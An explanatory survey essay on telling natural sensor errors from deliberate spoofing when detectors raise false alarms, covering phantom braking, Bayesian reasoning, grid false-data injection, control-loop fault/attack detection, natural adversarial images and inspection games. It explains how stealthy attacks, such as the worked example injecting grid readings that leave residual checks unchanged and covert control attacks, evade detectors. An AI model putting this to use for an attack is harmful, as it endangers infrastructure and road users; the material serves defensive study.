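# Telling natural error from deliberate spoofing when a sensor-based detector raises a false alarm

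## The problem and its basic terms

Sensor-based detectors sometimes report things that are not there. A ship-tracking screen may show a vessel on empty water, or a car may brake on a clear road. Engineers call such a report a false positive or false alarm. The cause may be a natural error, such as a software mistake, an instrument defect or a patch of fog. It may also be spoofing, in which someone deliberately produces a signal or data record to cause the false report. Deciding between the two is called cause attribution. Accident investigators, plant operators, coastguards and security staff do this work, often without an independent record of what was in front of the sensor.

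Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty street at dusk. The driver saw nobody. A technician opens the event log and finds one line, which records the time, the label "pedestrian", a distance of 14 metres, a confidence score of 0.91 and the command to brake. At least five different sequences of events could have produced that line.

- The classifier, the software that sorts parts of an image into kinds of object, took a signpost and its shadow for a person.
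- Dirt on the lens made a dark upright smear.
- Glare from the low sun washed out half the picture and left a shape with roughly human proportions.
- Somebody projected the picture of a person onto the road.
- Somebody with access to the car's internal network inserted a pedestrian into the data.

All five histories produce the same log line, because the line records only the end of the process and the histories differ in what happened earlier.

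### From signal to report

The process starts with light from the street. Glare, fog or a hard shadow can change that light before it reaches the car, and so can an attacker with a projector, who needs no access to the vehicle at all. The camera then turns the light into numbers. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), writes this step for any machine that couples software to a physical process as

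$$y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the true physical state at time step $k$, $v_k$ is whatever disturbs the measurement, and $y_k$ is the reading. Software further down the chain has $y_k$ to work with and never $x_k$. Dirt, drift and loose connectors enter here. So do some attacks: in one that Bulusu describes, a single acoustic tone sets the tiny gyroscope of a drone resonating, the gyroscope gives a biased rate of turn, and the drone becomes unstable.

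The software uses the numbers to compute features, which are compact descriptions of edges, outlines and textures. It then uses the features to compute a score for how well a patch of the image fits the class "pedestrian". A classifier can get this wrong even when the image is clean. An attacker can also target this step from outside the car by placing a pattern in the scene that raises the score.

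A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the engineers set it at 0.6, the detector reports a patch that scores 0.91 and ignores one that scores 0.55. A lower threshold catches more real pedestrians but also reports more that aren't there, so the designers accept some rate of false alarms in advance. A careless update or an intruder can change the threshold.

The report then travels as a message to the planning software and the log. Electrical interference can garble or delay it. An intruder can also forge the whole message, including the 0.91 score, without the sensor receiving any light or the detector extracting any features.

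In many self-driving cars, more software processes the detector's report before the car brakes. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same kind, describes how a fake car could cause braking. An attacker creates the fake car by feeding false returns to a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A fake car right in front of the bumper would trigger hard braking directly. But attackers still find it difficult to fake objects closer than 5 metres against modern sensors, so a moving fake car at medium range is more practical. The tracking software, which links detections from successive frames into one object, can fill in frames in which the attack fails. The prediction software then extends the fake car's path until it crosses the real car's, and the planning software brakes. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed this sequence from published attacks using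 expert judgement, not from an actual accident. Presumably, the tracking software would also fill in the gaps when a natural error appears in only some frames.

### Definitions

Whether a report is a *false positive* depends on exactly what it claims. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, covers a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. The radar software failed to save a setting and fell back on a default that places the radar further left than it really is. A slow vehicle in the left lane could then register as an obstacle for the truck. The vehicle and the radar echo were real, but the report that the truck had to brake for the vehicle was false.

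*Ground truth* is independent knowledge of what was present when the detector reported, so rereading the detector's log does not provide it.

*Natural error* covers every false positive without intent behind it. An *algorithmic error* is a wrong output that the recognition algorithm gives on an input nobody manipulated. A *sensor fault* is an unintended defect of the instrument, such as drift, a stuck value or a bad connection. Environmental disturbances like glare make up the rest. The borders are soft. In the Paccar trucks the radar hardware was apparently sound, and the software reasoned from a wrong mounting position. Bulusu keeps a separate class for cases of this sort, "control-semantic" faults, in which the machine's model of the world and the world itself have come apart. For cause attribution the Paccar case is easy anyway, since nobody meant it to happen. (Vocabulary varies between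 fields: Bulusu also speaks of "adversarial faults", while *sensor fault* in the sense just given excludes attacks.)

*Spoofing* is deliberately producing a signal or data record that makes a detector report something false. *Jamming* is deliberately drowning a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. For example, in GNSS, the family of satellite navigation systems that includes GPS and Galileo, a jammed receiver loses its position, while a spoofed receiver keeps showing a position that is wrong. Because jamming mostly leaves gaps, spoofing is the method usually suspected when an attacker causes a false positive.

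These definitions are awkward to apply because they depend on intent. A life-size photograph of a woman on the back of a bus can produce much the same camera image as a cardboard figure that a prankster has stood at the kerb. A false alarm from the photograph is a natural error because the advertiser did not mean to deceive cars, while one from the cardboard figure is spoofing if the prankster did.

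### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about false alarms tend to shift between whether the report was false, what caused it, and who was responsible. Two investigations by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), show how widely the answers to these questions can differ.

In January 2025 the regulator NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into some 295,000 Honda vehicles after owners complained of emergency braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda replied that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal operation. "Normal" could mean either that the car had reacted to something real or that it had raised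 a false alarm of a kind the design tolerates. The parties had not settled whether the alarms were false or, if they were, what had caused them.

Tesla's "phantom braking" left less doubt on that point. Drivers using the cruise-control and driver-assistance functions typically complained that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many described sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's own data corresponded with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates to address the problem, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

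That pattern fits a natural error in the camera software much better than an attack, but it is still circumstantial. Complaints had also risen and fallen with recalls and press coverage, so the decline is weaker evidence for the software updates than it appears from the numbers alone. The regulator closed the inquiry in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. It named no cause and said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

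Responsibility for a false alarm is a separate question from its cause, and someone can be responsible even if there was no attacker. Paccar has to answer for its radar software, and a workshop may have to answer for a lens it never cleaned. An investigator can also be sure that somebody used a projector without knowing who. Security specialists often use "attribution" to mean identifying the culprit, but cause attribution only establishes whether there was one.

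### Why the cause matters

For the technician with the one-line log, the five histories call for different work.

| What happened | Where it entered | Kind of cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier took a signpost for a person | Features and score | Algorithmic error | Retraining or a software update |
| Dirt on the lens | Sensor | Sensor fault | Cleaning or repair |
| Glare from low sun | Physical signal | Environmental disturbance | Recalibration, for instance of exposure or threshold |
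| Projected picture of a person | Physical signal | Spoofing | Saving the footage, searching the site, warning other drivers |
| Forged entry on the car's network | Message to planner and log | Spoofing | Isolating the network, preserving evidence, closing the way in |

The right response to a false alarm depends on its cause. Cleaning a lens does not remove an intruder who is still on the network, and a security team that takes a fleet off the road because of sun glare wastes money. The same holds in industry, where *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), a simulation study, links the probable cause of a strange reading to a decision that takes costs into account.

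### Why ground truth is usually missing

Researchers who run a simulation know the cause of every deviation, because they put it there. Nobody has that advantage in the field.

Often the conditions have changed before anyone can check them. By the time a driver reaches the dealer, the shadow and the angle of the sun are different, which may be one reason so many Honda dealers could not reproduce the braking. In other cases the place is too far away. Ships broadcast their identity and satellite-derived position over a radio system called AIS, but an analyst who sees a vessel on the screen hundreds of kilometres offshore cannot check by eye that it is there.

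The hardest case is when the suspect sensor is the only source of evidence. In the braking example, the only evidence for the pedestrian is the disputed log line itself. A second instrument helps only to the extent that there is reason to trust it. In the oilfield simulation, the researchers had to assume that the weather station was trustworthy, and they concede that an attacker who spoofed it would defeat the checks that depend on weather data.

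### Taxonomies of failure

Lists that cover both natural and deliberate failures are fairly recent in machine learning. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, is one of the early ones. It divides failures by intent. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system. One is the "adversarial example in the physical domain", such as eyewear with a design that fools face recognition. Its six unintentional failures include "common corruptions", where fog, noise or changed brightness harms image recognition, and "distributional shifts", where a system meets surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

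In their table of attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether each attacker breaks any technical rule of access. In seven of the eleven attacks, including physical adversarial examples, the attacker does not. A person who holds up a misleading picture to make the car brake has not broken into anything, so a clean access record does not rule out spoofing.

None of the six unintentional failures that Siva Kumar and colleagues list is a defect in the instrument. They define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which fits a badly specified objective better than a loose cable. They wrote the list so that engineers could plan for threats and policymakers could share a vocabulary. Applying the list requires already knowing whether an adversary was there.

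The current official US taxonomy, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers less on this point. In its latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify only attacks. They acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation also cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but leave these out of scope. They distinguish integrity violations, in which an adversary deliberately interferes with a system to make it produce the predictions the adversary wants, from availability breakdowns, in which an adversary denies other users timely and reliable access. This distinction resembles the one between spoofing and jamming.

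Only one of the five histories of the braking car, the projected pedestrian, clearly belongs in this scheme. The mistaken classifier, the dirty lens and the glare are excluded because they involve no adversary. The forged network entry is probably excluded too, since Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to traditional cybersecurity. That division is reasonable for people who write security standards, but an investigator can use the scheme only after deciding that there was an attack.

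Bulusu's scheme comes closer to the investigator's position because it covers both natural and deliberate causes. It classifies each disturbance by its origin (unintentional, adversarial or control-semantic), the layer where it first appears (for example the sensors, the controller or the network) and its effect (a corrupted value, disturbed timing or a model that no longer fits). A worn sensor that reads too high and a spoofed GPS receiver differ in origin, but both disturbances first appear in the sensor layer and corrupt a value. An investigator can often observe the layer and the effect but must infer the origin. Bulusu warns that purely statistical detectors have trouble here because adversarial faults are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances.

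## Why the false alarm alone does not reveal its cause

A false alarm is evidence about its cause only if one possible cause produces alarms of that kind more often than another. The braking car's log line, for instance, was compatible with five different sequences of events. Statisticians would treat the investigator's problem as a choice between two hypotheses: the false alarm was a natural error ($N$), or it was an attack ($A$). They would then ask how far a piece of evidence $E$ should shift the odds between them.

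### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid N)}$$

The prior odds, $P(A)/P(N)$, are the odds that a false alarm of this type comes from an attack rather than natural error, before anyone examines the evidence, $E$. The likelihood ratio, $P(E\mid A)/P(E\mid N)$, is how many times more probable the evidence is under attack than under natural error. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds of an attack given the evidence.

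Suppose that 2% of a car fleet's false alarms are attacks. A technician notices that the false pedestrian stayed exactly the same size for a full second while the car was moving, and has reason to think this oddity is five times as likely in an attack as in a natural error. Among 1,000 false alarms, 20 are attacks and 980 are natural errors. If the oddity appears in half of the attacks and a tenth of the natural errors, it appears in 10 attacks and 98 natural errors, so the probability of an attack is 10 out of 108, or about 9%. Any other pair of rates with the same five-to-one ratio would give the same probability.

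Evidence that clearly favours attack can still leave natural error much more probable. With a prior of 2%, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 49 to make the two causes equally probable. The prior matters as much as the evidence. If it were 20%, the same evidence would raise the probability of an attack to 56%. The 2% is invented, and a real investigator would have to base the prior on some view of who might want to deceive the detector.

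If the attacker imitates natural errors exactly, every piece of evidence is equally probable under either cause. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 2%. Finding nothing suspicious in such a case is therefore not evidence for or against an attack.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is easy to get wrong because natural errors have many causes. Suppose glare and misread signposts never produce a pedestrian of constant size, but a rare connector fault always does and accounts for one in fifty natural errors. A pedestrian of constant size then has a probability of 2% under natural error. If half of all attacks produce one, the likelihood ratio is 25 and the probability of an attack is 34%. A technician who didn't know about the connector fault would have ruled out natural error.

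The detector's confidence score alone does not reveal the cause, because a signpost with its shadow may score 0.91 as easily as a projected image does. The score helps only if attacks and natural errors tend to produce different scores.

### A limit on every test

One might hope that a cleverer test would get more out of the same data. There is a limit to this, and it depends on how much the two causes overlap in the evidence they produce. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the evidence under natural error and $Q$ its distribution under attack. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes $S$:

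$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when the two causes never produce the same evidence.

Any test comes down to a set $S$ of outcomes for which the investigator will say "attack". The investigator wrongly blames an attacker for a natural error with probability $P(S)$, and misses an attack with probability $1-Q(S)$. The sum of the two error probabilities is

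$$P(S) + 1 - Q(S) = 1-\big(Q(S)-P(S)\big) \ge 1-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

The bound holds however $S$ was chosen, so it applies to both a rule of thumb and a large neural network. Filtering or transforming the data beforehand cannot increase the distance. If the distance is 0, a test that detects 30% of attacks also misclassifies 30% of natural errors as attacks.

Suppose the evidence is a single reading that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 under natural error and 1 under attack. The threshold that minimizes the sum of the two error probabilities is halfway between the means, at 0.5. A natural error lands above it with probability 0.309, and an attack lands below it with the same probability. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.383, so no test can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below 0.617.

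More readings make the two causes much easier to distinguish. The average of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of one third, so the two means now lie three standard deviations apart. The total variation distance rises to 0.866, and the two error rates can fall to about 0.067 each, for a sum of about 0.134. But if only 20 of 1,000 false alarms are attacks, this test flags about 19 of them along with about 65 natural errors, so a flagged alarm has only a 22% chance of being an attack. A stricter cut that flags one natural error in a thousand would raise that chance to about 90%, but it would miss more than half of the attacks.

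The gain from nine readings rests on two assumptions. The readings must be independent, and nine frames of the same dirty lens are not. The attacker must also keep producing readings with a mean of 1. An attacker who brings the mean down to 0.1 leaves the investigator with a sum of errors of at least 0.88 after nine readings, and one who brings it to 0 leaves nothing to find, however many readings there are. (The researchers behind the oilfield simulation deliberately made some of their faults and attacks alike in this way.)

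### False data that fits the model

An attacker can use matrix algebra to reach a distance of 0 for one common type of check. This check looks for bad data by computing a residual, the difference between a measurement and the value predicted by a model or other sensors. Power grids rely on such checks, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an attacker can falsify meter readings without changing the residual.

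A grid's control centre receives $m$ meter readings, written as a vector $z$, and uses them to estimate $n$ unknown quantities $x$ that describe the state of the grid. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues studied, the two are related by

$$z = Hx + e$$

where the matrix $H$ encodes the layout and electrical properties of the grid and $e$ is meter error. Software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best and computes the residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$. If the length of $r$ exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers choose the threshold so that ordinary meter noise exceeds it with some small, known probability.

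Now let the attacker pick any vector $c$ and add $Hc$ to the readings. Because the estimate depends linearly on the readings, it moves by exactly $c$, and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

A small example makes this concrete. Two lines feed a town. One meter measures the power on the first line, another the power on the second line, and a third the total:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}10\\20\\30.3\end{pmatrix}$$

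The readings, in megawatts, don't quite add up because meters are never perfect. The software gives all three meters equal weight and estimates 10.1 and 20.1 megawatts on the two lines. The residual is $(-0.1,-0.1,0.1)$, with a length of 0.17. Suppose the threshold is 0.5.

If the first meter develops a fault and reads 5 too high, the readings become 15, 20 and 30.3. They no longer add up, the residual grows to 2.7, and the software reports bad data. An attacker who chooses $c=(5,0)$ instead adds $Hc=(5,0,5)$, which falsifies both the first meter and the total. The readings become 15, 20 and 35.3, which add up as closely as before, so the residual is still $(-0.1,-0.1,0.1)$. But the software estimates 15.1 megawatts on the first line. If that line has a limit of 12, the control room gets an overload alarm for a line that is carrying 10.

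The operators cannot tell from these readings what happened. A line that really carried 15 megawatts would give the same three numbers. A natural error would too, if the first meter and the total meter shared a faulty signal converter that added 5 to both readings. Because the data are identical under each explanation, the total variation distance is 0 and no calculation on the readings can identify the cause. A fourth measurement might help, if neither the attacker nor the faulty converter had affected it.

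Liu and colleagues proved that controlling more than $m-n$ meters is always enough for an attacker. In the example $m-n$ is 1, so any two of the three meters will do. Large grids have more redundancy, but very few meters are often still enough. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, ten were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

The attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance for noise. An attacker with access to only the first meter in the example could add about 1.1 megawatts to its reading before the residual reached the threshold. A meter that had drifted by the same amount would also pass the test.

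This attack is much harder to carry out on a real grid than the algebra implies. The attacker needs to know $H$, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in protected substations. Liu and colleagues also point out that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids and that experienced operators may notice something odd. These obstacles lower the prior probability of an attack, but they don't help an investigator who already has a consistent set of false readings tell from those readings what caused them.

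### Two ends of a control loop

The grid's control centre had only the readings that reached it. In a plant under automatic control, investigators can also ask what the equipment received and sent. A control station computes commands and sends them over a network to the plant, which sends measurements back. An attacker on the network can alter both. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines how faults and attacks affect the records at the control station and the plant.

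They treat each pair of command and measurement records as a point in a space of signals. The *image subspace* holds the pairs that a healthy, undisturbed plant could produce. A complementary *residual subspace* holds deviations from that behaviour. In the control station's records, faults and attacks both act on the residual subspace. The station can compute

$$r_{\text{station}} = r_{\text{plant}} - a_r$$

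where $r_{\text{plant}}$ contains noise and faults and $a_r$ is the attack's contribution, but it has no way to split the total into its parts.

At the plant, however, the equipment responds to a falsified command as it would to a genuine one. The command and measurement therefore remain consistent with each other, and the attack acts on the image subspace, while faults still act on the residual subspace. The received command is inconsistent with the control law, because it differs from the one the controller would have computed from the true measurement.

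A heating loop with invented numbers and no noise illustrates this. The heater warms a tank by 2 degrees for every kilowatt. The controller commands 9 kilowatts, minus a quarter of a kilowatt for each degree of warming reported to it. When nothing is wrong, the loop settles at 6 kilowatts and 12 degrees. The table shows where it settles in three other cases.

| Case | Command reaching heater | Reading at plant | Reading at station | Reading minus model, at station | Reading minus model, at plant | Command minus control law, at plant |
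|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 3 too high | 5.5 | 14 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the reading in transit | 5.5 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the reading and 0.75 to the command | 6 | 12 | 15 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The station's records are identical for the faulty thermometer and the attack on the reading alone. In both cases, it sent 5.5 kilowatts and received 14 degrees. Someone at the plant could tell the two apart immediately.

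The combined attack on reading and command matters most for false alarms. The two changes cancel each other's effect on the heater, which keeps working normally, but the station gets a large residual and reports a fault that does not exist. Li and colleagues describe attacks of this sort and complain that researchers have overlooked them. Such an attack could flood the operators with alarms and cut production. It could also trigger automatic fault handling, which would disturb a healthy plant.

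Separating the cases takes equipment that many plants may not have. The plant has to record each command as it arrives and each measurement before it enters the network. A computer there needs a model of the process, a copy of the control law, and the reference signal, which is the target that operators set (9 kilowatts in the heating loop). The result has to reach the operators by a route that the attacker cannot alter. In one of their three schemes, Li and colleagues send it over a well-encrypted channel. For plants whose target changes in real time, they propose adding to the command a correction that the plant computes locally and never transmits. The station can then look for attacks, but only while there is no fault, because a fault's effects would again mix with an attack's in the station's data.

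Some faults are hard to separate from an attack even at the plant. If a heater has lost a tenth of its power, the resulting error depends on the command, so an attacker who changes the command also changes the apparent size of the fault. The comparison with the control law still works in this case, but the plant's other residual reflects both the fault and the attack.

Measuring at both ends shows only where the data went wrong, not whether someone caused the error deliberately. Li and colleagues use "attack" to mean signals injected into the network, which leaves out a person who spoofs the sensor by holding a hot cloth against the thermometer. The records in that case look like those of a faulty thermometer. A defective network card that added 3 to every reading, on the other hand, would look like an attack.

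*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for distinguishing faults from attacks using two detectors, one at the controller and one at the plant. The controller's detector predicts the plant's measurement and checks whether the received value is too far from the prediction. The plant's detector runs a twin of the controller to predict the command and checks the command that arrives against that prediction. The rule classifies the event as a fault if only the controller's detector responds, an attack if only the plant's detector responds, and both a fault and an attack if both respond.

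Xue and colleagues designed the rule for stealthy attacks, which do not trigger the controller's detector. They tested it in simulation on a simplified flight model of a drone. In a *covert attack*, the attacker changes the command and subtracts the effect from the measurement, which hides the change from the controller. In the simulation, a covert attack triggered only the plant's detector, a fault triggered only the controller's detector, and the two together triggered both. Xue and colleagues also retuned the controller, which made covert attacks stand out more clearly for both the drone and a model of an electrical circuit.

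In a *replay attack*, the attacker records old measurements and sends them again. The plant's detector also responded to this attack. But when a fault happened during the replay, the old measurements hid it, so the rule reported only an attack. Xue and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest combining their detectors with active methods. They also assume that the target is zero or follows a fixed pattern, because it is usually not available to the plant in real time.

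These are demonstrations on two small linear models. Xue and colleagues plot the detectors' responses but give no rates of missed attacks or wrong attributions, so readers can't tell from these results how often the rule would be right in a factory.

The rule can also report a fault when there is only an attack, as the heating loop shows. Adding 3 to the reading in transit disturbs both detectors, so the rule would give "fault and attack" although nothing is broken. The combined attack, meant only to raise a false alarm, disturbs only the controller's detector, so the rule would give "fault" when somebody has staged one. Computing the plant's own output residual, as Li and colleagues recommend for fault detection, would reveal the deception in the heating loop, because a real fault would show up at the plant as well as at the station.

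### Ordinary images that fool detectors

The cause is also hard to identify because some natural errors are so strange that people take them for sabotage. Image classifiers make many such errors. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model fail, often by changing an image so slightly that people do not notice. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of ordinary, unaltered photographs that have a similar effect.

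ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 images covering 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. To build it, researchers downloaded many new pictures for those classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They removed every picture that either version classified correctly, even from a single crop, and every picture for which either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear and selected clear images by hand. For dragonflies, these steps reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, then 1,452, and finally 80.

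Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90%. Some drop was inevitable for ResNet-50, since they had selected the images because they fooled that network. The failures of networks with other designs are more telling. The best version of DeiT they tried, which has a quite different architecture, got 28.2%.

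The mistakes have recognisable causes. Classifiers had learned to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with a species of capuchin monkey. Across pictures of one swimming alligator, the prediction changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If a wildlife camera at a pond logged a lynx and then, a moment later, a squirrel, an investigator might well suspect that someone was spoofing it.

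A companion set, ImageNet-O, is closer to a detector's false alarms because the network detects something that isn't there. The set contains 2,000 images of things outside the classes that the network knows, each of which ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether low confidence could at least mark these images as unfamiliar. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% on a measure where random guessing gives about 16.7%.

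Training against deliberate attacks did not help with ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained to resist small malicious changes to images. Its accuracy was 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50's. A manufacturer who has hardened a camera system against attackers therefore can't assume that this also removed the natural errors that look like attacks.

These accuracy figures are out of date. CoCa, an image-and-text model that Google researchers presented in 2022, classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, roughly the estimated human accuracy. The images are still used to test robustness, for example in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text together. High scores on ImageNet-A show that newer models have overcome many of ResNet-50's weaknesses. They are less informative about whether the newer models have weaknesses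 of their own, and finding those would require filtering new photographs through those models. The audit also groups ImageNet-A with pictures that contain misleading words under "natural adversarial variants", so one category covers both untampered photographs and images to which somebody added a deceptive label.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses research suggesting that networks fooled by adversarial examples may be picking up features that help with prediction but that people cannot make sense of. Buckner argues that some of these features may be artefacts, which arise when real patterns in the data interact with the way the network processes them. Lens flare is a similar artefact in photography. Its bright rings come from light passing through the lens rather than from objects in the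 scene, and someone who understands them can work out where the sun was. If Buckner is right, an error can be systematic, repeatable and baffling to people, and so look purposeful, without anyone having designed it. An investigator should therefore be wary of treating an alarm's strangeness as a sign of intent.

Attackers can also exploit natural errors. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) extends the idea from classifiers to object detectors, which also locate objects in an image. Its dataset consists of unmodified photographs in which detectors report objects wrongly and with high confidence. Human annotators removed images that were mislabelled or unclear. The paper notes that an attacker can use these images as they are, without computing a special pattern or altering any pixels. Suppose the painted door of a delivery van happens to make passing cars brake. Someone who learns this can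 deliberately park the van by a busy road, and the cars' cameras will record the same pixels as when the driver stopped there for lunch.

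## Why the question needs an opponent

The camera images don't show whether somebody parked the painted delivery van by the road to make cars brake. To judge how likely that is, an investigator has to ask who would gain from it, how that person would have learned of the van's effect on cameras, and what they would risk by using it.

Engineers can measure how often natural errors occur by running a detector on a closed test track for a month and counting the false alarms. They can expect about as many next month in similar weather. Fog does not change in response to a better diagnosis, but attackers do. If a carmaker starts to check every false pedestrian that stays the same size as the car approaches, a competent attacker will project one that grows, or will give up and try something else. The number of attacks and their appearance therefore depend on the detector and on how people respond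 to its alarms. In the calculation of posterior odds, neither the prior probability of an attack nor the probability of the evidence under attack has a definite value until someone specifies the attacker's goals, options and costs.

An investigator can estimate the share of false alarms that are attacks by counting past attacks or by guessing. But past attackers faced an older detector, and a guess such as 2% rests on an unstated assumption about who might attack. A *competitive setting*, in which an opponent with stated goals and options acts against the detector, makes that assumption explicit. Analysts can model this setting as a game, or stage it by having contest organisers or a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) attack the detector.

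### A small inspection game

The usual model is an inspection game, which *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes as a conflict between an inspector, who verifies that another party follows the rules, and an inspectee, who may break them. A small version with invented numbers applies to the problem of false alarms.

Suppose a plant's sensors produce a discrepancy, a reading that disagrees with the others, on 5% of days when nobody interferes. An attacker can deliberately produce one that looks the same. The operator can accept a discrepancy as a natural error or investigate it, and an investigation always finds the cause in time to prevent harm. An attacker who does nothing gets 0. The other payoffs are as follows.

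| Cause of the discrepancy | Operator investigates | Operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | Operator loses 1 | Nobody loses anything |
| Attack | Operator loses 1, attacker loses 16 | Operator loses 20, attacker gains 4 |

No fixed policy for investigating discrepancies lasts. If the operator investigates them all, the attacker stays away and the operator is left investigating only natural errors, but if it investigates none, the attacker strikes every day. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with certain probabilities and neither can gain by changing its own.

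The attacker's payoffs determine how often the operator investigates. If the operator investigates a share $q$ of discrepancies, an attack brings the attacker on average

$$4(1-q) - 16q = 4 - 20q$$

This is zero when $q = 0.2$. The attacker would always attack if the operator investigated less than 20% of discrepancies and never attack if the operator investigated more, so in equilibrium the operator investigates exactly 20%.

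The operator's payoffs determine $p$, the probability that a discrepancy is an attack. The operator loses $20p$ on average by accepting a discrepancy and 1 by investigating it. The operator is willing to mix the two responses only if these losses are equal, which gives $p = 1/20$. This calculation does not involve $f$, the frequency of natural errors.

It does affect how often the attacker strikes. If attacks happen on a share $a$ of days, and natural discrepancies on a share $f$ of the remaining days, then

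$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)f} = \frac{1}{20}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{f}{19+f}$$

With $f = 0.05$ the attack rate is 0.26%. If the sensors get worse and $f$ doubles to 0.10, the attack rate rises to 0.52%, because the attacker can hide attacks among twice as many natural errors. An analyst who kept the old attack rate would calculate that only 2.6% of discrepancies were attacks and would advise the operator to stop investigating, and the attacker would then attack every day.

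In the game, raising the attacker's penalty from 16 to 36 also halves the share of discrepancies that the operator investigates, to 10%, but doesn't change the attack rate. Lowering the cost of an investigation from 1 to 0.5 reduces $p$ to 1/40 and roughly halves the attack rate.

The operator can do better by announcing a policy and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In the original equilibrium, a discrepancy appears on 5.25% of days and causes an average loss of 1 however the operator responds, so the average daily loss is 0.0525. If the operator credibly promises to investigate slightly more than 20% of discrepancies, a rational attacker never attacks, and the average daily loss falls to about 0.01. The operator must keep investigating at that rate even though the discrepancies are almost certainly natural.

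The same reasoning applies to the likelihood. Suppose discrepancies are either small or large, and four fifths of the natural ones are small. If the attacker can produce either kind with the same payoffs, the equilibrium requires $p = 1/20$ for both, which is possible only if four fifths of the attacks are small too. Size then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless as evidence, even though we did not assume that the attacker would imitate natural errors. An investigator who had seen only large attacks would have expected size to be a good clue.

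These results are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume. An attacker in a country that does not extradite may lose nothing by being found out, and would keep attacking unless the operator investigated everything. An attacker may also be careless or badly informed, and the equilibrium is little help in predicting what such an attacker will do.

### Missing nuclear material

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces inspection games to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties, where one side wants to cheat in secret and the other plans its inspections. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) adds that in the 1980s, in connection with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, researchers began studying games in which one side's loss need not equal the other's gain, and that they then allowed for inspections that raise false alarms and miss violations.

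Nuclear material accountancy is the case they worked out most fully. For each period, inspectors add the material that was in a plant at the start to the material that came in. They then subtract what went out and what remains. The result should be zero, but scales and chemical analyses have errors, so it rarely is. A missing kilogram may be a measurement error, or somebody may have diverted it to a weapons programme. (Strictly, the alarm is a false positive only in the first case, since in the second the material really has gone. The inspector still has to choose between an honest error and a deliberate act.)

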